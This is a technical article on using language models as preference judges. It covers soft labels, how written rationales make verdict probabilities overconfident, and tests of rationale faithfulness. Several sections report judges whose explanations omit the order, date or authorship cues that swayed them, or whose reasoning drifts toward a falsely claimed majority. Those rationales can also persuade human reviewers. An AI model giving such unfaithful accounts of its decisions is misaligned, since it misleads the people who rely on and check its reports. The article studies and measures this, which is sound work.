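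Ties remain common with newer judges. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports tie rates of 24.8% for GPT-5.2 and 57.8% for GPT-4.1-mini. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found that scores computed from the whole distribution usually did better than the single score the judge would write.

### Why one rationale makes a soft label overconfident

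A judge could write many different rationales for the same comparison. If x is the prompt with both responses, c a rationale and v the verdict, the overall probability of a verdict is

$$P(v \mid x) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\; P(v \mid x, c)$$

Suppose the judge writes only two kinds of rationale for the kitten summaries. In 60% of attempts, the rationale focuses on coverage, and the judge then gives "1" a probability of 0.98. In the other 40%, the rationale identifies the Giardia diagnosis as invented, and the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.03. The overall probability of "1" is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.60, so the judge's preference is fairly uncertain.

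A labeling run with one rationale per order would record 0.98 or 0.03, depending on which rationale the judge wrote, and never the 0.60. Greedy decoding doesn't help, since it would probably produce the coverage rationale and 0.98 every time. The recorded number shows only which verdict follows from that particular rationale.

The size of the loss can be calculated. Write q for the probability of "1" after a given rationale and p for its average over all rationales. The variance of the verdict then splits into two parts:

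$$p(1-p) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}_{\text{after the rationale}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(q)}_{\text{between rationales}}$$

In the example, this is 0.24 = 0.02 + 0.22. About nine tenths of the uncertainty is about which rationale the judge will write, and the verdict probability after a single rationale leaves out that part. Training a reward model on the label 0.98 would push its score gap toward about 3.9, whereas a label of 0.60 would push it toward 0.4. Nobody can list every possible rationale, but averaging the verdict probabilities from several sampled rationales estimates the sum over all of them.

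The label-only probability is not the same as that sum. A judge that writes nothing has to weigh coverage against the invented detail internally, and may do so better or worse than it would on average by writing a rationale. But it doesn't commit to one line of argument before giving the label.

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) reports an extreme case from fact-checking. Judges decided whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it, conflicts or is insufficient, and had to give their reasoning before the verdict. In 279 outputs from the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the chosen verdict always had a probability of at least 0.99998. In 57 of them, the judge chose "supports" or "refutes" although the official label was "conflicting", and that label was not among the 20 most probable tokens. Xu concludes that the judge had settled on a verdict in its reasoning and that the verdict token only copied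 it. A near-zero probability for a label after a rationale is therefore no evidence that the judge never considered that label.

### Four judges with and without rationales

Wang, Zhang and Choi measured the narrowing directly. The table shows the average standard deviation of the judgment distribution on RewardBench, with the lowest option set to 0 and the highest to 1. Each arrow goes from the label-only value to the rationale-first value.

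| What the judge does | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores each response separately | 0.103 → 0.039 | 0.101 → 0.060 |
| Scores both in one prompt | 0.066 → 0.042 | 0.106 → 0.054 |
| Names the winner | 0.065 → 0.002 | 0.318 → 0.215 |

On the scale from 1 to 9, GPT-4o's separate scores typically varied by 0.8 points without a rationale and by 0.3 with one. When GPT-4o named the winner, there was little uncertainty even without a rationale. The standard deviation was 0.065, and with two options it equals √(p(1 − p)), so the favored response had a probability of about 0.996. The distributions also narrowed on MT-Bench for both judges in all three formats.

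The next table gives accuracy when the label comes from the mean, again from label-only to rationale-first.

| Judge and test set | Scores separately | Scores together | Names the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 88.0 → 87.4 | 87.6 → 87.1 | 90.5 → 88.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 79.3 → 72.7 | 76.8 → 72.1 | 68.6 → 74.2 |
| Mistral-7B, RewardBench | 72.1 → 63.8 | 71.0 → 68.1 | 59.1 → 63.9 |
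| Prometheus-2-7B, RewardBench | 75.2 → 64.6 | 70.8 → 70.5 | 48.8 → 69.7 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 83.2 → 83.6 | 86.8 → 86.3 | 85.9 → 87.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 81.5 → 78.7 | 81.2 → 82.3 | 76.5 → 80.0 |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 74.0 → 62.6 | 80.4 → 80.0 | 65.5 → 73.5 |
| Prometheus-2-7B, MT-Bench | 81.6 → 72.1 | 80.9 → 78.3 | 33.4 → 75.4 |

Label-only did better in 30 of 40 cases across the two scoring formats, counting RewardBench's four parts separately. The large differences all occurred with the small judges, mostly when they scored responses separately. GPT-4o's scores were about equally accurate with or without a rationale.

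The narrowing seems to explain much of the small judges' loss. Averaged over the four judges, dropping the rationale from separate scoring on RewardBench raised accuracy by 6.5 points when the label came from the mean score, but by only 1.4 points when it came from the most probable score. If the rationales had mainly made the judges' assessments worse, both gains should have been large.

Llama's accuracy fell most on RewardBench's mathematics and coding questions, from 81.9% without a rationale to 70.2% with one. The prompt asked for a short explanation rather than a solution. Reasoning mode produced large gains on such questions, but that experiment compared long working with a short explanation, never with a label alone. The two results are compatible, because a short explanation could lower accuracy while long working raises it above the level for a label alone.

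The pattern reversed when the small judges had to name the winner, and all three were more accurate with a rationale on both test sets. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that comparing two responses at once is hard for a small model, so the benefit of reasoning outweighs the information lost from the distribution. Without a rationale, scoring both responses in one prompt recovered much of the difference, perhaps because the two scores serve as an intermediate step.

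GPT-4o was also more accurate with a rationale when it named the winner on MT-Bench, at 87.3% compared with 85.9%, or about 16 more correct comparisons. On RewardBench, it was more accurate without one. The researchers recommend label-only prompts in all cases, with large judges naming the winner and small ones scoring each response separately. But they tried only one rationale prompt per format, and none that had the judge solve the problem first.

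A soft label should match how people's votes divide, so the mean squared error between the label and the share of votes is a better measure than accuracy. On all 1,814 MT-Bench comparisons, including those where raters disagreed, GPT-4o's error when naming the winner was 0.101 without a rationale and 0.136 with one. The rationale made GPT-4o slightly better at picking winners but made its probabilities worse, so it might be more useful to someone who only counts wins than to someone who trains on soft labels.

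Rationales also changed the form of GPT-4o's position bias. On RewardBench, swapping the order of the responses shifted its probabilities by an average of 0.087 without a rationale and 0.086 with one, but the average squared shift rose from 0.037 to 0.083. With a rationale, the two averages are so close that nearly every shift must be near 0 or near 1, which means that swapping left most verdicts unchanged and completely reversed a few.

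### What a score below chance means

Prometheus's 33.4% on MT-Bench needs a different explanation. A judge that guesses or goes only by position scores about 50%. On 1,132 comparisons, chance typically moves a score by 1.5 points, so 33.4% is far too low to be due to chance. Reversing every label would have given 66.6%.

The probabilities thus contained information about which response people preferred, but they tended to favor the other one. Poor reasoning alone would not cause this. The judge was also capable of evaluating these responses, since it reached 81.6% on the same comparisons when it scored each response separately without a rationale.

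The answer format is a more likely cause. The judge had to give its preference as ">" or "<", and for the small models the researchers wrote the start of the label-only answer. Prometheus may have matched the symbols to the wrong responses, or favored one symbol in a way that averaging did not fully cancel. A rationale would help by letting the judge state its preference in words first.

The 42-point gap between the two formats in the Prometheus result shows that the label-only test failed to capture distinctions the judge could evidently make, so it should not count as the value of reasoning. Nobody has diagnosed the cause. Trying a few comparisons with an obvious winner would expose such a failure before a large run.

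### How Constitutional AI limited its probabilities

Bai and colleagues encountered the overconfidence problem in 2022. Without rationales, their judge's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, so answers with a probability of 0.7 were right about 70% of the time. Training on those soft labels worked much better than training on hard ones. When the judge wrote a rationale first, the rationale usually stated which option was better, and the probabilities came out close to 0 or 1. They noted that they could not get proper soft labels this way without sampling several rationales per comparison.

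The researchers found that limiting the judge's probabilities to between 20% and 80% improved results slightly. Limiting them to between 40% and 60% improved results further, so they used that range. Without a limit, the assistant trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses. The researchers based these choices on the quality of the responses they saw and give no figures for the comparison.

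Under the narrower limit, 0.98 becomes 0.60 and 0.03 becomes 0.40. This stops the reward model from learning huge score gaps, but it does not recover the judge's real uncertainty. If the rationale made the judge sure of each, an obvious winner and a barely better response both get 0.60, so the labels are in effect hard labels with a fixed, low confidence.

### What the activations contain

Even the full set of verdict probabilities may leave out information the judge has computed. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) examined activations, the internal numbers a model computes between reading the prompt and producing a token, in 50 open judges. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the human label from these numbers, without changing the judge.

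On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the judges' verdicts matched the human labels 45.6% of the time after averaging both orders, while the probe reached 84.6%. Length explains part of the probe's accuracy. The right response in this set is usually the shorter one, and a rule that always prefers the shorter response scores 80%. When the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels, so some real preference information remained.

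The size of the benefit varied greatly between test sets. The last column shows how well length alone predicted the human label.

| Test set | Averaged verdict | Probe | Length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 68.4% | 90.7% | 96% |
| LLMBar adversarial | 45.6% | 84.6% | 80% |
| MT-Bench | 69.7% | 75.6% | 62% |
| Arena | 61.6% | 63.1% | 59% |
| JudgeBench | 54.5% | 54.8% | 52% |
| Anthropic's dialogues | 58.2% | 55.5% | 49% |

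The probe helped most where length strongly predicted the label, and hardly at all on Arena or JudgeBench. It did worse than the averaged verdict on the dialogues. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a probe is worth training when length alone predicts at least 75% of the labels. Few sets of ordinary human preference labels will meet that threshold.

A successful probe shows that a classifier trained on human labels can find the information, not that the judge used it. LLMBar gives little reason to expect a short rationale to help the judge use it, since rationales barely changed the average agreement of 25 models on the adversarial pairs.

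In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) found a similar gap when three open models judged whether answers to mathematics problems were correct. If only 5% of the answers could be reviewed, selecting them with a probe caught more errors than selecting them by the judge's own probabilities in all six tests, by a median of 7.4 percentage points. The probes ranked answers less well on a different set of problems. Anyone using a probe therefore needs open weights and new human labels for each new kind of comparison.

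### Getting probabilities from an API, or doing without

Most commercial judges are available only through an API, the interface through which a program sends prompts and receives answers. If the API returns token probabilities, the first task is to find the right token. Xu told a judge to answer with a single letter, but the letter was not always the first token, and its closest rivals were punctuation marks instead of other verdicts. Several tokens can also express the same verdict, such as "1" with and without a space before it. Gulati and Wunder add these up. If V₁ and V₂ are the sets of tokens for the two verdicts and π(t) is the probability of token t, then

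$$p_1 = \frac{\sum_{t \in V_1} \pi(t)}{\sum_{t \in V_1} \pi(t) + \sum_{t \in V_2} \pi(t)}$$

An API may show only the 20 most probable tokens, which is enough for two verdicts but not for a long scale. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench responses from 1 to 99 without a rationale, the visible scores covered only 88% of the probability.

Many APIs hide the probabilities for some models or settings. Support can differ by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, according to OpenAI's API reference, *Create chat completion*. OpenAI has not provided the probabilities for reasoning models since o1-preview, according to a reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on its developer forum. In January 2026 a developer wrote in another thread there, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, that both models returned them with reasoning switched off, but not when the output had to follow a fixed JSON format.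 Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* could get them from GPT-5.4 but not from GPT-5.4-mini. The quickest way to check whether they are available is a single test call with the exact model and settings.

Switching to a provider that returns probabilities can change the labels. When Xu ran GPT-OSS-120B through two providers with the same prompts and greedy decoding, the verdicts matched on only 217 of 279 claims. The new provider's verdicts therefore need checking against the old ones before anyone combines the two sets.

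Another option is to run a label-only judge several times and count its verdicts. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) sampled ten scores per response, and at least one in five differed from the most frequent score, so repeated runs can reveal uncertainty. The sampling temperature should be 1, because a lower one exaggerates the judge's confidence. At 0.7, for example, a true probability of 0.60 would appear as about 0.64. An estimate from ten runs has a typical error of 0.15. A rationale-first judge needs to write a new rationale for each run, since resampling only the verdict after the same rationale would nearly always give the same answer.

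A judge can also state its confidence. One prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* asks for the probability that Response A is better, as a number between 0 and 1 with no explanation. The judge generates this number like any other text, so it may not match how often the judge is right. Checking this requires a sample of human votes.

The substitute that needs the least extra compute uses the two runs that order swapping already requires. If both verdicts favor the same response, the label is 1 for that response, and if they conflict, it is 0.5. A label limited to those values is crude, but it keeps a verdict that reverses when the order is swapped from counting as a clear win.

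## Testing whether the rationale produced the verdict

In Lee and colleagues' tests, judges that wrote a rationale still sometimes reversed their verdicts when the two summaries swapped places. Each model's reversals strongly favored one position, whereas random reversals would favor both about equally. PaLM 2 L chose the same position in both orders on 18% of pairs, and in 94% of those cases it chose the summary shown first. The middle-sized PaLM 2 S did so on 21% of pairs and chose the second summary in 91% of those cases. For PaLM 2 XS, which also favored the second summary, the figures were 56% and 99%.

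Lee and colleagues did not count how many rationales mentioned the order. But if a judge praises Summary 1's coverage and would have chosen Summary 2 had the order been reversed, its rationale leaves out something that affected the verdict. Whether someone can trust a rationale depends on three separate questions, illustrated here with the kitten summaries.

| Question | Example | How to find out |
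|---|---|---|
| Is the rationale true of the responses? | Does Summary 2 really leave out the disclaimer? | Read the summaries |
| Did it determine the verdict? | Would the judge still choose Summary 1 if the rationale said both summaries had the disclaimer? | Edit the rationale and read the label again |
| Does it mention what determined the verdict? | If Summary 1 won because it came first, does the rationale say so? | Change the suspected cause and compare |

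The answers to these questions can differ, since a judge may correctly describe the coverage of both summaries but choose between them by length. It may also be wrong about the responses and act on its error, as GPT-4 probably did when it copied a miscount and marked the correct answer wrong. Only the last two questions concern faithfulness, and researchers have often skipped them. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) discusses several studies in which rationales brought judges' scores closer to human ones, and notes that none examined whether the rationales were faithful.

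### Changing something irrelevant

The most common test, which comes from research on question-answering models, adds or changes something that should not affect the verdict. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues biased models toward particular answers, and the models' reasoning supported those answers without mentioning the bias. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues put an answer in the prompt as a hint. Reasoning models often followed the hint but rarely acknowledged it.

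For a judge, the test has four steps.

1. Judge each comparison normally, and repeat some of them unchanged to see how often the verdict varies by itself.
2. Change one thing that has no bearing on quality. For example, swap the order, pad one response with repetition, label it "written in 2025", or state that most people prefer it.
3. Count the verdicts that move toward the response with the cue and those that move away from it.
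4. Among the changed verdicts, count the rationales that give the cue as a reason.

Tests for length bias need extra care because people often prefer longer responses too. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), twelve judges chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons, while people did so in 60.2% of the same comparisons. Only the 4.7-point difference suggests a bias that people do not share.

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, labeled responses with a supposed date or type of author. GPT-4o chose the first answer to a factual question 72% of the time when its label said 2025 and the other's said 1950. With the labels swapped, it chose the same answer 42% of the time. The shift of 30 points is a minimum for the share of verdicts that changed. If t is the share that followed the newer label and a the share that moved against it, then

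$$\text{shift} = t - a, \qquad \text{changed verdicts} = t + a$$

With t = 35% and a = 5%, for instance, the shift is 30 points but 40% of the verdicts changed. None of the explanations from GPT-4o or the other judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, mentioned a label.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and more labels. The table shows results for 100 pairs of stories from LitBench. Shifts are in percentage points toward the named label, and the adjacent columns show how many explanations mentioned the label.

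| Judge | Shift toward "2025" | Mentioned | Shift toward "educated" | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama3-70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

With only 100 pairs, shifts under about ten points could be due to chance, but most of the shifts here are far larger. GPT-4o's shifts for the date labels are identical in the two papers, so those figures should count as one result.

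In both experiments, the verdict came before the explanation, so the explanation could not have influenced it. The results show that explanations written afterwards leave out important causes, but not that a rationale written first would do the same.

A mention is also weak evidence that the judge used the cue. On factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the authors' supposed ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, yet swapping those labels shifted its choices by only three points. A judge may mention a label to dismiss it, so *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) counts only statements that the hint influenced the answer. Such statements are hard to find automatically. When a small open model searched for them, human annotators judged only 36% of the cases it flagged to be correct, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. Anyone running this test should check a sample of the flagged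 rationales by hand.

One possible remedy is to make the judge collect evidence before stating a preference. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this on pairs of summaries that were paraphrases of each other, so neither was better. They labeled one as written by a language model and the other as written by an older program, then reversed the labels. With an ordinary prompt, five small open judges changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time. In the evidence-first procedure, the judge writes notes with quotations but no verdict, then scores the summaries using only those notes. Verdicts under this procedure changed 5% to 22% of the time.

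Much of that stability may come from ties. Without labels, the evidence-first judges called 82% to 94% of the pairs ties, which is the right answer for paraphrases, while the ordinary prompt produced almost none. The result may not carry over to pairs with a real difference. Tapwal and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the judge to evaluate four criteria before deciding, and the verdicts still changed 76% to 82% of the time. But its output format put the verdict before the explanation, so the judge could not write out its evaluation first.

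### When a bias works through the rationale

A judge that reasons first can still be biased, and the bias may affect the verdict through the reasoning. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, told judges that most people preferred the response labeled as worse. They compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family without trained reasoning. The table shows accuracy on four sets of preference pairs before and after the false statement.

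| Test set | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Emerton-DPO | 70% → 25% | 73% → 37% |
| Orca-DPO | 78% → 42% | 71% → 54% |
| Py-DPO | 75% → 45% | 74% → 58% |
| Truthy-DPO | 62% → 43% | 63% → 50% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are about as vulnerable as other models on preference data. R1 lost many correct verdicts, but fewer than V3 on each of the four sets. The smaller differences are uncertain because accuracy varied between experiments even without an added cue. For example, GPT-4o's baseline accuracy on Emerton-DPO was 76%, 66% and 78% in three experiments.

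Wang and colleagues also read the reasoning of R1 and a smaller reasoning model. By their account, the reasoning starts with the judge's own evaluation, turns to the majority's disagreement, and gradually changes the criteria until they favor the majority's choice. A reader could spot this in the full reasoning, but a short final explanation might show only the new criteria. The researchers do not say how often this happened.

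The order in which options are presented can also affect the verdict through the rationale. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) had models compare two plans for a machine-learning experiment, one from a published paper and the other a copy with a single added flaw, which typically changed only 2% of the text. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 chose the sound plan in about 66% of individual judgments, but it did so in both orders for only 43% of pairs. Its choice therefore changed with the order for about 2 × (66 − 43) = 46% of pairs.

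A judge that favored the first plan would sometimes be right without noticing the flaw. To test for this, Ebadian and colleagues took the pairs that a model got right in only one order and had another model check whether the rationale for the correct verdict named the added flaw. It did in 92% of cases for Opus 4.6 and 76% for the weaker Haiku 4.5. So the judge usually had the right reason in one order but missed or excused the same flaw in the other. In one example, a judge treated the exclusion of certain failures as a warning sign in one order, but in the other it wrote that the exclusion handled the problem "perfectly".

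The order of the responses probably changed which details the judge took into account or how it weighed them, and the rationale then led to the verdict. Such a rationale can explain quite well what determined the verdict and still leave out the order's influence, so a convincing rationale is no substitute for order swapping.

More reasoning often weakens these biases without removing them. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Qwen3-4B gave the same verdict after the two responses swapped places 83% of the time with reasoning mode off and 91% with it on. Turning reasoning on also raised the share of unchanged verdicts from 87% to 92% when the prompt claimed that 90% of people favored one response, and from 74% to 83% when the worse response was padded.

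The effect of reasoning also depends on the judge model. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had models decide legal disputes, then decide them again with the order of the parties and their arguments reversed. GPT-5-nano changed its decision in 58% of disputes with minimal reasoning and 31% with medium. The larger GPT-5.1 changed its decision in 14% of disputes with low reasoning and 17% with medium.

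### Cutting and corrupting the rationale

Changing the prompt can reveal a hidden cause, but it does not show whether the judge relied on its rationale. A more direct method is to edit the rationale and see whether the verdict changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed four versions of this test for multiple-choice questions.

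- **Cutting:** keep only the first few sentences of the reasoning, then ask for the answer.
- **Corrupting:** put a mistake into one sentence, let the model continue from there, then ask for the answer.
- **Paraphrasing:** reword the beginning and let the model continue, in case the exact wording matters more than the meaning.
- **Filler:** replace all the reasoning with dots, in case the model only benefits from having more tokens to compute with.

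The researchers ran the tests on a 175-billion-parameter assistant. The table shows four of their eight tasks. The middle columns give the share of answers that differed from the original answer, averaged over the places where they cut or corrupted the reasoning.

| Task | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 44% | 52% | 28% → 43% |
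| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 26% | 31% | 42% → 43% |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 12% | 23% | 71% → 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 2% | 7% | 96% → 96% |

The model relied heavily on its reasoning in algebra and hardly at all in easy science. On the logic questions, editing the reasoning changed many answers, yet reasoning raised accuracy by only about a point, so a rationale can determine a verdict without making it much more accurate. Replacing the reasoning with filler dots did not raise accuracy on any task, and paraphrasing it made little difference, which suggests that the gains came from what the reasoning said.

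The two-step procedure makes the cutting test easy to apply to a judge, because the researcher already pastes the rationale into a second prompt. If the rationale has n sentences, the researcher reads the probability of "1" after each of them:

$$p_k = P(\text{"1"} \mid x, c_1, \ldots, c_k), \qquad k = 0, 1, \ldots, n$$

Here p₀ is the probability with no rationale, and pₙ is the probability that would normally become the label. Suppose the judge's probability for the kitten summaries starts at 0.60. It rises to 0.75 after a sentence about the disclaimer, falls to 0.45 after one about the invented Giardia diagnosis, and ends at 0.97 after the judge writes that the missing fee matters more. The sentence about the fee had the largest effect. To corrupt the rationale, the researcher could write that Summary 2 does mention the fee and see whether the verdict changes.

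Researchers have to remove sentences that name a winner from the rationale before testing it, because the model may only be copying its verdict from them, as it did in Xu's fact-checking test. If a researcher changes "Summary 1 is better" to "Summary 2 is better" and the label changes to match, that doesn't show whether the reasons before that sentence mattered.

The same set-up could show how position bias reaches the label. The researcher would take the rationale from the swapped run, renumber the summaries in it to match the original order, and insert it into the original prompt. If the label follows the inserted rationale, the order influenced the label through the rationale. If the label stays with the same position, the order affects the verdict directly and the rationale has little effect.

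Newer models often settle on an answer well before they stop writing. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured several reasoning models' answer probabilities after each reasoning step. The models typically shifted sharply from temporary guesses to a stable answer, often in a single step, and the rest of the reasoning had no effect. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

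How early a model settles on its answer depends on the question's difficulty. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read the final answer from a model's activations. On easier questions that mostly required recall, the probes could find the answer long before it appeared in the text. The researchers could cut up to 80% of the tokens on these questions, compared with up to 30% on difficult science questions. Neither study tested judges, but a judge probably decides early and then keeps writing when the comparison is obvious.

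### Why an unchanged label proves little

The simplest test compares the label before and after the rationale (p₀ and pₙ in the notation above) and needs one extra label-only call for each order. A high share of unchanged labels may seem to show that the rationales merely justify decisions the judge had already made. For single answers, *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) similarly classifies later steps as unfaithful if replacing them with filler does not change the answer.

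That conclusion is too strong, partly because there are only two possible labels. Suppose a label-only judge and a rationale-first judge each choose the right response 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of comparisons. On easy comparisons, such as the factual ones where Zhang and colleagues found reasoning redundant, both judges will nearly always be right, so adding a rationale will usually leave the label unchanged.

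A judge can also use a rationale to check and confirm its initial verdict. In the cyclist example, it might give the correct answer, 24 km/h, a probability of 0.6 before writing anything. It then works out the travel times, gets 24 km/h, and raises the probability to 0.99. The label stays the same, but the calculation could have changed it. A researcher can test this by changing the result in the rationale to 25 km/h. If the judge then chooses the other response, its verdict depended on the calculation.

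A rationale that has no effect on the verdict may still be faithful. A judge could notice the invented diagnosis while reading Summary 1, choose Summary 2 for that reason, and then give that reason in its rationale. Lanham and colleagues likewise note that reasoning written after the decision can still describe it correctly, although there is less reason to expect that it will.

Activations give better evidence of an early decision than an unchanged label does. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple probe could predict a model's final answer before the model wrote any reasoning. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction changed the answer far more often than equally large shifts in other directions, so the early signal was a cause of the answer, not just a sign of it. The test requires open weights, and the paper did not try it on judges.

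A label may change because the judge followed a biased opening sentence, so a changed label doesn't prove that the reasoning was good. The number of changed labels shows how much the rationale could matter, but only a comparison with human labels shows whether the changes were improvements.

### How rationales affect people who check labels

Developers often have people review a sample of AI labels. A rationale makes the review faster, but it may also make a wrong label more convincing. When participants' choices on MT-Bench differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's judgment. The participants called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%.

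Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 can help people judge better. That may be true, since raters do overlook things. But the researchers did not show raters an equally well-written argument for the other answer, so we can't tell whether GPT-4 corrected the raters or persuaded them. The order-swap experiments show that a judge can often argue for either answer. A reviewer who sees only one argument does not know that the judge would have written the other if the responses had been swapped.

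Reading an explanation closely may not reveal whether it is faithful to the decision. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three AI judges rated the correctness of the reasons that language models had given for denying requests. They gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings hardly separated faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, scoring 0.54 to 0.56 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. People might do better than these AI judges, but a false account of a decision can sound plausible to them too.

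*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) calls passive approval of AI labels the "rubber-stamp effect" and suggests measuring it by secretly reversing some labels. If the labels come with rationales, the reversed ones would need rationales that argue for the wrong response, or reviewers could notice the mismatch. If reviewers approve most of the reversed labels, their approval of the others is little evidence that those labels are right. As a simple precaution, reviewers can record their own choice before they see the judge's label and rationale. This shows whether they later change their minds, and their first choice can still be used to measure agreement.

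### Uses of an unfaithful rationale

A rationale can be useful even if it does not explain the verdict. For example, a reviewer can check the claim "Summary 1 names Giardia, which is not in the post" in seconds, whether or not it influenced the judge. The reviewer should also check whether the same criticism applies to the other response, because a judge can defend a biased choice with selected true statements.

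Explanations written after a decision may also contain real information about the model. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) gave other models a model's explanation and asked them to predict how that model would answer related questions. For the weaker of two predictors, explanations written after the answer improved the average score by 0.315 and reasoning written before it improved the score by 0.302, so writing the reasons first gave no clear advantage.

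Labels can become more accurate even if the rationales aren't faithful. The Qwen3 judges made fewer errors with reasoning mode on, and that improvement is real even if their rationales left out some of what produced the verdicts. Someone who only needs labels can measure how often they match human judgments and ignore the rationales.

Ignoring the rationales is risky if the labels will train another model. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) found that judges can make the same choices as people for different reasons, and that even the strongest models' rationales were less than 40% consistent with human ones. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges chose the right response but gave reasons that conflicted with a reference judgment. This rate helped predict how well later training with those judges would work, beyond what label accuracy alone predicted.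 A judge with the wrong reasons may do well on familiar comparisons but fail when training produces new kinds of responses. Both papers compare rationales with reference reasons. This does not test whether the rationale caused the verdict, but a reviewer can make the comparison without access to the judge's internals.

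## Sampling several rationales and combining their verdicts

A judge's first rationale for the kitten summaries may focus on coverage and favor Summary 1, while its next may point out the invented diagnosis and favor Summary 2. If a developer samples several rationales and combines their verdicts, the label should depend less on any one rationale. Researchers call this method self-consistency, and it began as a way to solve mathematics problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that using 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on a set of grade-school questions from 56.5% to 74.4%. The results for judges are much more mixed.

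### From several rationales to one label

1. The developer sets the sampling temperature above zero, typically between 0.7 and 1.0, so that the judge writes a different rationale each time.
2. The judge writes K rationales in separate calls, so that none can influence another, and gives a verdict after each.
3. The judge does the same with the responses in the opposite order.
4. The developer combines all the verdicts into one label.

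There are two main ways to do the last step. Majority voting counts the verdicts and keeps the winner. Averaging uses the verdict probabilities. If qᵢ is the probability that the judge gives Summary 1 after rationale i, and N is the number of rationales in both orders together, then

$$\text{majority: Summary 1 wins if } \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[q_i > 0.5] > \frac{N}{2}, \qquad \text{average: } \bar{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i$$

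Majority voting and averaging can pick different winners. If three rationales give Summary 1 probabilities of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.05, it wins the vote two to one, but the average is 0.40, which favors Summary 2. This is uncommon because the probabilities are usually close to 0 or 1 after a rationale. With 0.98, 0.97 and 0.03, both methods choose Summary 1, but the majority label is 1 and the average is 0.66. Averaging is therefore the better choice for soft labels.

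In mathematics, the correct answer can win a vote even if the model reaches it only 30% of the time, as long as its wrong answers are all different. But a pairwise judge has only two possible verdicts, so all its mistakes count for the same wrong response. More votes therefore help only on pairs where the judge is right more than half the time.

### A test in which sampling lowered agreement

Lee and colleagues tried self-consistency on the Reddit summaries. They had PaLM 2 L generate 16 rationales for each order of the two summaries, then averaged the resulting probabilities.

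| Rationales per order | Temperature | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (greedy) | 78.0% |
| 16 | 0.3 | 76.2% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 75.1% |
| 16 | 0.7 | 74.0% |
| 16 | 1.0 | 72.8% |

Agreement fell at every temperature, and it fell more at higher ones. The largest drop was about 180 comparisons out of 3,500, far more than chance would explain. Four rationales per order did about as well as 16, with differences of at most 0.4 points.

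The researchers read some of the rationales and found no common pattern behind the drop. They suggest that sampling at a higher temperature produces worse rationales than greedy decoding. The rationale that credited the Giardia diagnosis to the wrong summary is consistent with this, since it was sampled at a temperature of 1.0.

The experiment can't confirm that explanation, because it has no result for a single rationale above temperature zero. Averaging 16 rationales at a temperature of 1.0 gave 72.8% agreement. If one rationale at that temperature would have given 69%, averaging added almost four points, but not enough to make up for the rationales' lower quality. If one would have given 75%, averaging lowered agreement.

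Greedy decoding is also a stronger baseline than a typical sample. It probably tends to produce the judge's most common argument, so its verdict may already match the majority vote.

### When more votes help

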